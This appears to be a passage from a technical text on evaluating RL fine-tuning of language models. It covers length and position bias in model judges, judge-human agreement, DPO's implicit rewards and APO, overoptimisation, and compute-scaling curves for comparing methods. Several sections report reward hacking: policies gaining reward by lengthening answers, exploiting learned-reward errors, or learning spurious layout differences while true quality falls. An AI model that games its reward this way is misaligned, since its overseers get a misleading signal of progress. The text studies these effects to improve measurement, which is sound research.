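| Data set | Average tokens before and after ordinary PPO | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate, ordinary PPO | Win rate, length-only reward |
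|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (general questions) | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack (technical questions) | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD (dialogue) | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The length-only reward did about as well as the learned rewards, so a win rate above 50% doesn't show that a policy has learned anything from a reward model beyond writing longer responses.

The judges' preferences didn't depend on length alone, though. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight answers from the starting policy gave an average of 141 tokens and a win rate of 48%. The length-only policy averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suggest that its KL penalty discouraged padding and repetition, so the policy learned to add description instead.

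Changing the prompt can have a similar effect without any training. In the AlpacaEval benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with baseline answers, which also come from GPT-4 Turbo. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) prompted the baseline model to be concise or detailed. Its concise answers had a win rate of 22.9% against its ordinary answers, and its detailed answers had a win rate of 64.3%.

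Their correction fits the judge's choices with a regression:

P(win) = sigmoid(model + φ · tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + instruction).

The first term stands for the model's general advantage, the second for length, and the third for how the two models differ on easy and hard instructions. Setting the length term to 0 gives an estimate of how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. The same two win rates then become 41.9% and 51.6%.

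The correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98. The evidence for that increase is suggestive (p = 0.07), and public voters may have a length bias too. Some long answers are also better than concise ones because they contain more. A sensible graph shows the raw and corrected win rates, with the average length in a panel below.

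Judges can also favour whichever answer comes first. AlpacaEval randomises the order, so this bias favours neither model on average, but it still distorts the win rate. Suppose a judge picks the first answer regardless of quality in 30% of comparisons and prefers the better policy in 73% of the rest. With random order, that policy wins only 66% of all comparisons, and its lead shrinks from 174 Elo points to 117. Showing each pair in both orders reveals the bias, because the judge's choice changes when the answers swap places.

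### How well model judges agree with people

Model judges either score one answer at a time or choose between two, a distinction that *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) describes as direct assessment and pairwise comparison. Recent studies mostly check such judges by counting how often they give the same verdict as a person. Many also report Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

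which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews 13 studies in which LLM judges' agreement with experts ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%. People also disagree with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), where the task was to decide whether a response broke a given rule, human annotators agreed with each other 88.9% of the time (κ = 0.76), and the judge agreed with them 86.7% of the time (κ = 0.71). In the April 2022 paper, Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons.

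A judge can appear to outperform human raters when their agreement scores measure different things. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026) reports agreement of 0.724 between its judges and the human majority, compared with 0.560 among five individual raters, on a scale similar to kappa. A majority vote cancels out some individual errors, so it is easier to agree with than a single rater. The sample also had only 30 responses.

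How often a judge agrees with human annotators also depends on the task. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) had a judge classify how models respond when users disagree with them. When two human annotators agreed, the judge matched them 84% to 96% of the time on most labels, but only 45% of the time on the hardest label, which had four options. Reducing the options to two raised the match rate to 85%. *RAVEL* (2026) tested whether a judge could tell which of two texts expert annotators had scored higher, and found that giving the judge a high-quality reference text helped more than any other part of its instructions.

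A model judge can agree with people on most pairs and still favour one method. Suppose people prefer methods A and B equally often, and the judge agrees with them on 83% of pairs. If the judge's errors favour each method equally often, B's win rate stays at 50%. If all the errors favour B, perhaps because its answers are longer, B's win rate rises to 67%. Researchers who use a model judge should therefore have people judge a sample of the same pairs and check whether the errors favour one method.

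### Plotting helpfulness against harmlessness

Averaging two preference scores can hide a trade-off between them. Suppose three policies start at 0 on both scales. The first gains 200 Elo points in helpfulness and loses 200 in harmlessness, the second gains 50 in both, and the third gains 150 in helpfulness and loses 50 in harmlessness. Their averages are 0, 50 and 50, so the first looks unchanged and the other two look equally good, although the third has become less safe.

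Averaging Elo scores for helpfulness and harmlessness also treats 100 points of one as equal in value to 100 points of the other. But an Elo gap, like a reward gap, reflects how reliably judges prefer the higher scorer, so equal gaps may not be equally important.

*Constitutional AI* instead plots harmlessness against helpfulness, with a curve through each method's checkpoints. The constitutional policies were more harmless at a given level of helpfulness, which an average couldn't have shown. This kind of graph is useful when goals conflict. A developer can also set a minimum for harmlessness and use the graph to choose the most helpful checkpoint above it. An average is reasonable when no minimum applies and the developer can justify the weights, for instance by how serious each kind of failure is.

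The two axes don't necessarily separate helpfulness from harmlessness cleanly. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, a policy trained without helpfulness data became less and less helpful. Its harmlessness ratings also fell, because the workers had instructions to penalise evasion. At 250 training steps it was as harmless as the constitutional policy, so comparing only final checkpoints would have missed its best point. A graph of the two scores needs step numbers beside the points, as a reward-KL graph does, and error bars in both directions. Bai and colleagues left the error bars out of their graph for clarity.

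### Advantages over learned reward

A preference score summarises choices that judges made, so its meaning doesn't depend on a reward model's calibration. When the judges are people, the score is also independent of the reward model that training exploits. This independence was valuable in the April 2022 curves, where relying on the reward model alone would have greatly exaggerated the improvement.

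This independence requires many comparisons. *Constitutional AI* used more than 18,000, but its average checkpoint took part in only about 860 for helpfulness and 680 for harmlessness. Choices made within one conversation aren't fully independent, so they carry less information than the same number of independent choices would.

People can also prefer answers that are wrong. The Anthropic researchers didn't expect crowdworkers to check facts, and found that the workers often chose responses with broken links. Workers preferred one trained model to professional writers about 57% of the time, but the researchers say this result may not carry over to real tasks. Truthfulness therefore needs a separate test, as in the InstructGPT project.

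The most useful change to the harmlessness curves in *Constitutional AI* would be to have the same workers judge the same pairs under both sets of instructions. One curve would show which responses they found less harmful, and the other which they preferred when evasion counted against a response. If only the second curve fell late in training, the decline would be due to evasion. Both sets of instructions should appear beside the graph, along with the models in the pool, the rule for ties and the number of wins in each pairing, so that other researchers can refit the ratings.

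## Reward curves in direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on preference data without a separate reward model. Its training logs still contain curves labelled "rewards", which the software computes from the policy's own probabilities. These curves resemble PPO's learned-reward curves but measure a different quantity.

### How DPO turns probabilities into rewards

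DPO reverses the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, in which each answer's probability is proportional to π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β). Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β · ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β · ln Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Z depends on the prompt but not on the answer, so it cancels when researchers subtract the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. The remaining term, β · ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) ), is the implicit reward. DPO puts it into the usual reward-model loss,

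−log sigmoid( r(chosen) − r(rejected) ),

so the policy itself supplies the scores.

The logs usually show four curves: the average implicit reward of the chosen answers, the same average for the rejected answers, the margin between the two, and the preference accuracy, which is the share of pairs with a positive margin.

At iteration 0 the policy is identical to the reference policy, so every answer has an implicit reward of 0, however good or bad it is. An implicit reward of 0 always means that the answer is as probable under the policy as under the reference policy, whereas 0 has no fixed meaning for a learned reward. But two runs that start from very different checkpoints both begin at 0, so their curves can't show which policy is better.

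The curves also return to 0 whenever researchers update the reference policy. In *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained policies in several rounds, using each round's final policy as the next round's reference. Performance improved with every round, even though the implicit reward must restart at 0 each time.

### Margins and beta

Suppose that during training the log probability of a chosen answer falls by 20 and that of the rejected answer falls by 60.

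| | Chosen | Rejected | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in log probability | −20 | −60 | 40 |
| Implicit reward, β = 0.1 | −2 | −6 | 4 |
| Implicit reward, β = 0.5 | −10 | −30 | 20 |

With β = 0.1, the margin has grown from 0 to 4, the pair counts as correct in the accuracy curve, and its loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.02. But both answers have become less likely, and the policy is now about 500 million times less likely to write the chosen answer word for word. This drop is less drastic than it sounds because small changes at each token compound. If the answer has 200 tokens, each token's probability fell by about 10% on average.

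The same policy can have a margin of 4 or 20, for example, depending on the β used to compute it. Dividing each curve by its β puts DPO runs with different values of β in the same unit, the change in log probability in nats.

β also affects how quickly the logged margin climbs. With plain gradient descent, the margin's initial slope is proportional to β², because β multiplies both the gradient and the reward computed from it. With optimisers that rescale their steps, such as RMSProp, the slope is roughly proportional to β. A run with a high β can thus have a steeper margin curve while its policy changes no faster.

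Other direct methods complicate the comparison further. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) replaces DPO's loss with (m − 1)², where m is the margin, so its margin should level off near 1, whereas DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows. On a shared graph, IPO would seem to have stalled when its margin had reached the target. SimPO has no reference policy and uses β times the average log probability per token, so its "reward" doesn't start at 0.

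### Where the lost probability goes

When the chosen and rejected answers both become less likely, other answers have to become more likely, but the DPO loss doesn't control which ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* illustrates this with three possible answers, A, B and C, and two contradictory records, one preferring A to B and the other preferring B to A. C appears in neither record. If the reference policy makes A and B equally likely, any policy that keeps them equally likely has the lowest possible loss. A policy that writes A half the time and B half the time therefore has the same loss as one that almost always writes C but keeps A and B equally likely.

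Both policies have a margin of 0, so plotting only the margin hides the difference between them. Separate curves for the two answers would show it, because A and B have very negative implicit rewards under the policy that writes C.

The researchers also trained a small network to choose paths through a tree, using a single preference between two paths. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to paths outside the training data. The DPO results varied considerably between runs.

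A falling curve for the chosen answers isn't necessarily a bad sign. Researchers often fine-tune the reference policy on the chosen answers before DPO begins, so these answers resemble its own. Averaged over the reference policy's own answers, the log ratio equals −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is never positive. Almost any change to the policy will then push the curve below 0.

In the sky example, the log ratios are 0.59 for A and −1.61 for B. Their average over the reference policy's answers is −0.51, even though the trained policy has improved.

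The same study plotted win rates against the size of this fall in likelihood. Win rates rose as the fall grew, then declined once it passed a certain point.

### When the chosen answers should become less likely

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, argue that whether training should raise or lower the likelihood of the chosen answers depends on how good the policy already is. If the chosen answers in a data set typically deserve 8 out of 10, the rejected ones 6, and the policy's own answers 9, making the chosen answers more likely would make the policy worse, even though the annotators ranked every pair correctly.

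DPO specifies only that the margin should grow. Anchored preference optimisation (APO) also specifies the direction in which each answer's probability should move. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested two versions:

APO-zero loss = −sigmoid(r(chosen)) + sigmoid(r(rejected))

APO-down loss = sigmoid(r(chosen)) − sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

APO-zero makes chosen answers more likely and rejected answers less likely. APO-down makes both less likely, and the rejected answers more so.

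They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on four data sets built from the same 32,000 prompts:

- **Off-policy judge** contains answers that other models wrote and a GPT-4 model ranked. Models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote about 80% of the chosen answers.
- **On-policy judge** contains pairs of the policy's own answers, ranked by GPT-4 Turbo.
- **CLAIR** (Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions) pairs each of the policy's answers with a version that GPT-4 Turbo had minimally improved.
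- **Stronger Preferred** pairs the policy's answer with a new one that GPT-4 Turbo wrote from scratch.

Each run lasted 18 epochs with β = 0.1. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested a checkpoint from every epoch on the June and August 2024 versions of MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored about 41% before training. The table gives the average change over the 18 checkpoints, in percentage points, with the June version first.

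| Data set | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy judge | −0.7 / +2.9 | −2.0 / +1.3 | +0.6 / +3.5 |
| On-policy judge | +0.6 / +2.7 | 0.0 / +2.2 | +1.6 / +3.1 |
| CLAIR | −1.7 / +2.8 | +2.9 / +4.4 | −5.2 / −3.6 |
| Stronger Preferred | −6.9 / −4.4 | −2.7 / −12.0 | −12.5 / +0.2 |

APO-zero produced the highest implicit rewards on every data set, for both chosen and rejected answers, and APO-down produced the lowest. Higher rewards did not always mean a better policy. APO-zero performed best on CLAIR, where the chosen answers were better than the policy's own. On the off-policy data, where most of the chosen answers came from weaker models, APO-down had the best average on both versions of the benchmark.

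DPO's rewards followed APO-zero's early in training and then dropped towards APO-down's. A reader who saw only the first part of a DPO graph could misjudge whether the likelihoods would eventually rise or fall.

### Similar curves, different policies

The CLAIR and Stronger Preferred runs had very similar reward curves, but their benchmark scores differed widely. With APO-zero, the best CLAIR checkpoint improved the June score by 7.65 points, while the best Stronger Preferred checkpoint scored 1.70 points below the untrained model. With DPO, the best CLAIR checkpoint scored 0.55 points above the untrained model, and the best Stronger Preferred checkpoint scored 5.00 points below it. A score on the benchmark's 988 questions has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so chance in the choice of questions is unlikely to explain the APO-zero gap.

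D'Oosterlinck and colleagues attribute the difference in results to how the two answers in each pair differ. A model can lower a contrastive loss by exploiting any difference between them. In CLAIR, most differences are improvements, because GPT-4 Turbo was told to copy whatever it didn't correct. In Stronger Preferred, the two answers may also differ in layout, tone or choice of examples. Token overlap between the two answers was 43% for CLAIR pairs and 24% for Stronger Preferred pairs.

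The fine-tuning results support this explanation. When D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained the policy to imitate the chosen answers in Stronger Preferred, its average score rose by 0.5 points on the June benchmark and 2.7 on the August one. The chosen answers were therefore useful, and the damage appeared when training contrasted them with the rejected ones. But the experiment doesn't identify which irrelevant differences the policy learned.

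CLAIR wasn't better under every loss. With APO-down, the Stronger Preferred run had the higher average on the August benchmark, but its answers also became about 10,000 characters longer, which suggests that something had gone wrong.

Each data set's reward curves came from 100 held-out pairs drawn from that same data set, so a spurious pattern that runs through the whole data set also appears in the held-out pairs. If GPT-4 Turbo's answers always have a recognisable layout, a policy that has learned only the layout will also separate the held-out pairs. The margin is then evidence that the policy can tell the two kinds of answer apart, but not that it answers questions well.

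The policy can still be more likely to write the rejected answer when the reward margin is positive. Suppose a chosen answer's log probability rises from −150 to −140 and the rejected answer's falls from −100 to −130. With β = 0.1, the implicit rewards are +1 and −3, so the margin is 4 and the pair counts as correct. But the policy is still about 22,000 times more likely to write the rejected answer. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues saw this pattern in their CLAIR runs, where the average reward margin was positive but the average log-probability margin stayed negative. The rejected answers in CLAIR came from the policy itself, so they started out much more likely than the revisions used as chosen answers.

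### Overoptimisation without a reward model

DPO can also train a policy past its best point, as PPO does when it optimises a proxy too hard. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tested DPO, IPO and SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) on 92,000 preference pairs of Reddit summaries. SLiC uses the loss max(0, 1 − m), which is zero once the margin m reaches 1. The researchers trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using seven values of β for each method. A small β gives the policy a wide KL budget, which lets it drift further from the reference model. GPT-4 Turbo compared each policy's summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the data set.

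Win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. With wide KL budgets, the policies reached their best win rate after about a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse as the divergence kept growing. At a batch size of 128, that is about 180 updates, and the learning rate was still warming up for the first 150. The researchers tested just a few checkpoints per run, so the real peak could be somewhat earlier or later.

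The smallest model drifted furthest and deteriorated almost at once. The largest was more resistant to overoptimisation and showed little or none with IPO. The same rise and fall appeared with a different model, Gemma 2 2B, on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data.

Preference accuracy during training had almost no correlation with win rate for DPO and SLiC. IPO showed a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models did better on both measures. The correlation disappeared within each model size. Training loss was equally uninformative about win rate. A win rate from 256 posts has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so noise could hide a weak relationship but not a strong one.

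The implicit reward also depended partly on length. The length of a policy's answers predicted their implicit rewards best for the smallest model and for tight KL budgets. Adding a length penalty to DPO changed the relationship between win rate and KL divergence, but it didn't prevent overoptimisation.

In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) saw a smaller disagreement between DPO's own metrics and an outside score when they evaluated a DPO run every half epoch. Loss and accuracy on held-out pairs were best after one epoch, but a separate reward model gave slightly higher scores to the policy's answers after half an epoch. The researchers suspect this happens because learning to rank answers and learning to write good ones are equivalent in DPO only if the optimisation is perfect. With limited data, a policy can become better at ranking existing answers without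 writing better ones.

### Comparing DPO and PPO on a learned reward

DPO's implicit reward and PPO's learned reward can't be plotted on the same axis, so a comparison needs a score that applies to both. Some researchers use the reward model from PPO training. In a study mainly about the abilities that models lose during alignment, Lin and colleagues used a learned reward to score PPO, DPO and a method based on best-of-n sampling.

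Comparing DPO and PPO by reward model score is unfair to DPO if PPO trained against that reward model, because DPO never optimises it directly and PPO can gain points by exploiting its errors. Suppose PPO raises that score by 3 units and DPO by 2, but an independent scorer on a comparable scale gives PPO a gain of 1.0 and DPO a gain of 1.2. The first comparison shows which method better maximises the score from PPO's reward model. Using DPO's implicit reward instead would favour DPO.

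Learned rewards can still be used to compare the two methods if the scorer trained neither policy, because then PPO hasn't optimised it directly either and DPO has no special handicap. The scorer also needs to be reasonably independent of the data that trained the two policies, and the researchers have to choose checkpoints by the same rule. Lin and colleagues kept the best of three PPO runs but chose their DPO checkpoint by its loss on held-out pairs, and that checkpoint didn't have the highest reward.

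A fair comparison also depends on what information each method receives. Sun and colleagues treated a large reward model, Nemotron-4-340B-RM, as the true judge and had it label preference pairs for DPO. They didn't test PPO, and the closest method they tested was REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each sampled answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt. One version of RLOO optimised the judge's scores directly, while another optimised a reward model trained on the judge's preferences. The table shows the judge's average score on held-out prompts, followed by the win rate over the starting policy.

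| Method | Training signal | 8-billion-parameter policy | 70-billion-parameter policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | None | 5.284 / 50% | 5.469 / 50% |
| DPO | Judge's preference pairs | 5.503 / 70.5% | 5.805 / 81.7% |
| RLOO | Judge's own scores | 5.617 / 77.9% | 5.796 / 78.5% |
| RLOO | Learned reward model | 5.335 / 57.3% | 5.484 / 52.6% |

With direct access to the judge, RLOO clearly beat DPO on the smaller policy and did about as well on the larger one. When it used a learned reward model instead, RLOO barely improved on the starting policy. Sun and colleagues also found that the learned reward kept rising while the judge's score fell. The results for the smaller policy are averages of three runs, but each result for the larger one comes from a single run.

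Comparing DPO with the RLOO version that used a learned reward model is closer to ordinary practice, where developers have people's choices but can't ask those people to score every new answer. The comparison doesn't establish that DPO is better than reinforcement learning, however. Sun and colleagues trained the reward model in a straightforward way and left better methods to future work, so RLOO's poor result may be due more to that reward model than to the algorithm. The judge is also a model, so its preferences may not match people's.

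The graph by D'Oosterlinck and colleagues could be fixed by scoring the CLAIR and Stronger Preferred policies on the same held-out pairs and plotting the implicit rewards for chosen and rejected answers separately, in nats. A second panel should show how a common evaluator rates new answers from each checkpoint, because implicit rewards on existing pairs don't show what the policy now writes. This panel is most important when comparing DPO with PPO. Those comparisons should use an evaluator that was not used to train either policy, and the caption should list the preference data and reward models available to each method.

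## Curves that cross as training gets longer

The ranking of methods can depend on when training stops, even when a common evaluator scores them all on the same held-out prompts. One method may improve quickly and level off, while another starts slowly and overtakes it. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) try to predict such crossings from the early part of each run in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*.

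Their project used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour). Most runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems whose final answers software could check. Every 100 updates, the researchers tested the policy on 1,000 held-out problems, with 16 answers to each, and recorded the pass rate. Because a pass rate can't exceed 1, we can ask what ceiling a method is approaching.

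### Ceiling, midpoint and steepness

Khatri and colleagues fit each run with an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B).

Here C is the training compute so far, R is the pass rate at that point and R₀ is the starting pass rate. A is the ceiling that the curve approaches with unlimited training. Cmid is the compute at which the policy has made half its total gain. B is the steepness, and a larger B concentrates more of the gain around Cmid.

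Two invented methods, X and Y, both start at 0.30 and have B = 1.5. X has a ceiling of 0.52 and a midpoint of 1,000 GPU-hours, while Y has a ceiling of 0.61 and a midpoint of 3,000 GPU-hours.

| GPU-hours | Method X | Method Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| 2,000 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| 4,400 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| 100,000 | 0.52 | 0.61 |

A graph that ends at 4,000 GPU-hours would show X ahead throughout. X is the better choice for a developer with 3,000 GPU-hours available, and Y is better for one with 10,000. Khatri and colleagues advise raising the ceiling first and improving speed second, which suits developers who can train well past the crossing.

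A single number can't always describe how fast a curve rises. The compute needed to reach 90% of the total gain is Cmid × 9^(1/B), where Cmid is the compute at which half the gain is reached and B is the curve's steepness. In one run on both mathematics and code, the fitted midpoint was 1,675 GPU-hours for code and 2,896 for mathematics, and the steepness was 1.09 for code and 2.05 for mathematics. Code therefore reached half its gain sooner but needed about 12,600 GPU-hours to reach 90%, compared with about 8,500 for mathematics.

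### Which choices raised the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues combined existing techniques into a recipe they call ScaleRL. The table shows the fitted values for the standard recipe and for runs that changed one setting. Scout is a larger model that uses only some of its parameters for each token.

| Run | Midpoint (GPU-hours) | Steepness | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScaleRL, 8-billion-parameter model | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 |
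| Batch size 2,048 instead of 768 | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 |
| Answers of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 |
| Scout instead of the smaller model | 4,242 | 1.65 | 0.710 |
| 8 answers per problem instead of 16, same batch size | 2,542 | 2.44 | 0.585 |

The two batch sizes give a real example of crossing curves. If both runs start at a pass rate of 0.30, the fitted curves predict a pass rate of 0.60 for the smaller batch and 0.53 for the larger one at 16,000 GPU-hours, with the larger batch catching up at about 38,000. If the starting rate is between 0.2 and 0.4, the curves cross between about 30,000 and 45,000 GPU-hours. Many of the project's comparisons lasted 16,000 GPU-hours, so choosing a batch size by the final score of such a run would have favoured the smaller one.

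Whether the curves cross also depends on the test. On outside benchmarks, the runs with smaller batches stopped improving early, even though their pass rate on the held-out problems kept rising. Khatri and colleagues report that the larger batch did better on these benchmarks at every stage.

Two other changes to an early version of the recipe also raised the ceiling. The processors that generate answers and those that train the model compute slightly different token probabilities. Using more precise 32-bit arithmetic in the final layer reduced this mismatch and raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Replacing the DAPO loss function with either of two newer ones, CISPO or GSPO, also raised the ceiling by a large margin.

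These gains largely disappeared when Khatri and colleagues started from the finished recipe and reversed one choice at a time. All the ceilings stayed within the margin of error, including those for runs without 32-bit arithmetic or with the DAPO loss. Going back to DAPO mainly slowed learning, lowering the steepness from 2.01 to 1.77. Whether a technique raises the ceiling thus depends on what else is in the recipe. For instance, 32-bit arithmetic seemed redundant here but still helped Scout.

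The paper is inconsistent about two other choices, so neither is a clear example of a change that affects only speed. The abstract lists the data curriculum and the off-policy algorithm (how training uses answers from slightly older versions of the policy) among the choices that mainly affect speed. But in the main experiments, the paper attributes a higher ceiling to the curriculum, which drops problems the policy already solves at least 90% of the time. The main text describes the off-policy algorithm's effect on the ceiling as slight, while an appendix lists the algorithm as a choice that affects the ceiling.

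### How well the extrapolations held

To estimate the error on A, the fitted ceiling, Khatri and colleagues trained ScaleRL three times. A varied by at most ±0.015, and they took ±0.02 as a reasonable margin. Two runs at opposite ends of the ±0.015 range would differ by 0.03, so the 0.035 gain from the larger batch only slightly exceeds the variation between repeated runs. The researchers treat the number of answers per problem as unimportant, even though the ceilings for 8 and 16 answers differ by 0.025.

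They give no general error margin for steepness because the error depends on the ceiling. When two methods have similar ceilings, they refit both curves using the average of the two ceilings, then compare steepness.

The longest test fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with the larger batch, then continued training to 100,000. The later measurements closely followed the predicted curve. For Scout, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 hours also predicted the results well up to 45,000. The 16,000-hour comparisons followed curves fitted to their first half.

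However, these predictions were easier than the number of hours makes them seem. According to the fitted values, the longest run had already made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and would have made 98% by 100,000. With a starting pass rate of 0.30, the rise left to predict between those two points was only 0.016, which is less than the margin of error on the ceiling. A forecast of no further improvement would have been off by only about that much. The result is good evidence that the run was levelling off, but it does little to show that the method can predict a distant crossing.

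The choice of formula also affects the predicted ceiling. A power law, R = A − D/C^B with a constant D, gave the longest run a ceiling of 1.0 when fitted to data from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours and 0.74 when fitted to data from 5,000 to 50,000. The sigmoid gave 0.645 for both ranges, and the run levelled off near 0.65. The search for the sigmoid's ceiling covered only values from 0.45 to 0.80, so it could not have returned 1.0, but 0.645 is well inside those limits.

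When fitting curves, Khatri and colleagues usually leave out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when the pass rate rises almost in a straight line. Including them made little difference for stable runs. The fits assume that a run stays stable, because a rising sigmoid can't fall. In the comparison with other published recipes, a GRPO run (group relative policy optimisation, which scores each answer against others to the same prompt) became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours as more of its answers hit the length limit. Its early curve couldn't have predicted the decline, but the rising share of cut-off answers was a warning sign.

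*Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) uses each unstable run's best observed score as its ceiling. This is a reasonable way to describe a failed run, but it compares a score that one policy reached with scores that other policies may never reach. For the other runs, the paper removes outliers before fitting the curve, which reduces noise but could also remove the first signs of a collapse.

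### When early data can't determine the ceiling

Early in training, C is much smaller than Cmid, and the sigmoid is approximately

R ≈ R₀ + (A − R₀) × (C/Cmid)^B.

A higher ceiling then looks almost the same as an earlier midpoint. Suppose a third method, Z, has the same start and steepness as Y but a ceiling of 0.92 and a midpoint of 4,760 GPU-hours. At 500 hours, Y and Z both have a pass rate of 0.32. At 1,000 hours, Y is at 0.350 and Z is at 0.354, a gap about as large as the sampling error for a pass rate based on 16,000 answers. By 10,000 hours, Y is at 0.57 and Z is at 0.77.

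Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They trained language models on human chess games, then on synthetic reasoning, and finally used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles with a single best solution. Most runs ended before their curves levelled off, and the data did not reliably determine the ceiling. They fitted ceilings only for ten runs with 20-million-parameter models, and estimated that doing the same for larger models would take roughly ten times as much reinforcement learning compute per run.

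For the rest of their analysis, they fitted a straight line to the pass rate against the logarithm of compute. Its slope is the gain from each tenfold increase in compute. If the true curve is a sigmoid, the slope at any point is

B × ln 10 × (R − R₀)/(A − R₀) × (A − R).

The slope is largest halfway to the ceiling and small near either end. A good policy can therefore have a low slope with little left to gain. Shen and colleagues saw this when stronger models approached the limit on easy puzzles.

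In the invented example, X has the higher pass rate and the steeper slope at 1,000 GPU-hours (0.19 against 0.14 per tenfold increase in hours), so straight lines extended from there would not cross. At 3,000 hours, Y still trails by 0.03, but its slope is 0.27 and X's is 0.10. Lines extended from that point cross at about 4,500 hours, close to the true 4,400. Readers can therefore use local slopes to anticipate a fairly near crossing without estimating either ceiling.

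Shen and colleagues used their slopes to predict the results of runs they had left out of the fit. The typical error was about 0.02 when they left out one run at a time, but 0.05 when they left out every run of the largest model (680 million parameters). They warn that the straight line is a local approximation and doesn't imply unlimited improvement. A similar pattern appeared in a smaller experiment with mathematics problems.

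A close fit to past data doesn't settle which formula to extrapolate. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describe the error rate L = 1 − pass rate with

log L = −k × log C + E,

where k and E depend on the size of the model. Taken literally, this formula has no ceiling below 100%, so every model would eventually solve every problem. An alternative formula in their appendix, an S-shaped curve with a minimum error rate, fits the same experiments about as well. Both explain more than 99% of the variation.

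*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives theoretical reasons for fitting either a sigmoid or a straight line over a limited range. They find that these fits predict later training better for some training data and evaluation domains than for others.

A close fit can also mislead because neighbouring points in one run aren't independent. In *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026), the correlation between neighbouring errors was above 0.8, so the usual statistics overstated the evidence for one formula over another. The researchers also fitted each formula to the first 70% of the points and tested it on the rest, which is more informative for forecasting.

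### What goes on the horizontal axis

Whether two curves cross can depend on the horizontal axis. Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematics problems. At equal compute, the 32-billion-parameter model did better than the 72-billion-parameter one at first, but the larger model eventually reached a higher pass rate (0.61 against 0.54 for the base versions). The larger model needs about 2.25 times as much arithmetic per token, so the smaller one gets more training for the same compute. When Tan and colleagues plotted error against the amount of training data instead, the larger models did better throughout.

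The same study varied the number of answers per problem for a 7-billion-parameter model. The model learned the most from a given number of problems with 32 answers each, so 32 is the better choice if good problems are scarce. But fewer answers worked better on small compute budgets, and more answers worked better on large ones.

| Horizontal axis | Methods it favours |
|---|---|
| Updates | Those that use large batches or do a lot of work per update |
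| Problems | Those that write many answers to each problem |
| Answers | Those that write long answers or use large models |
| Tokens | Those that use large models or extra models for scoring |
| Arithmetic operations | Those that leave processors idle while waiting |
| GPU-hours | Those with efficient software or faster processors |
| Wall-clock time | Those that run on the most processors |

Plotting reward against the number of updates can hide an improvement in speed. *AsyncFlow* (2025) compares a system that generates answers and trains the policy at the same time with one that alternates between them. The two reward curves were nearly identical at equal numbers of updates, but the first system processed data much faster.

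*PipelineRL* (2025) separates the two sources of speed with the equation

reward gain per hour = reward gain per answer × answers per hour.

PipelineRL sends new parameters to the processors that generate answers without waiting for the answers in progress to finish. It learned about as much from each answer as some conventional configurations did, but it generated answers much faster. Its curve is therefore about level with theirs when plotted against the number of answers, but clearly ahead when plotted against time. Both plots are useful because the first describes the learning algorithm and the second describes the complete system.

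Better software can also move a crossing without changing either learning algorithm. If an engineer halves the GPU-hours that method Y needs, its midpoint falls from 3,000 to 1,500, and Y overtakes X at about 1,000 GPU-hours instead of 4,400. This is why Shen and colleagues measure compute in arithmetic operations, although they acknowledge that time matters for the actual cost. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) notes that comparisons of wall-clock time require standardised hardware.

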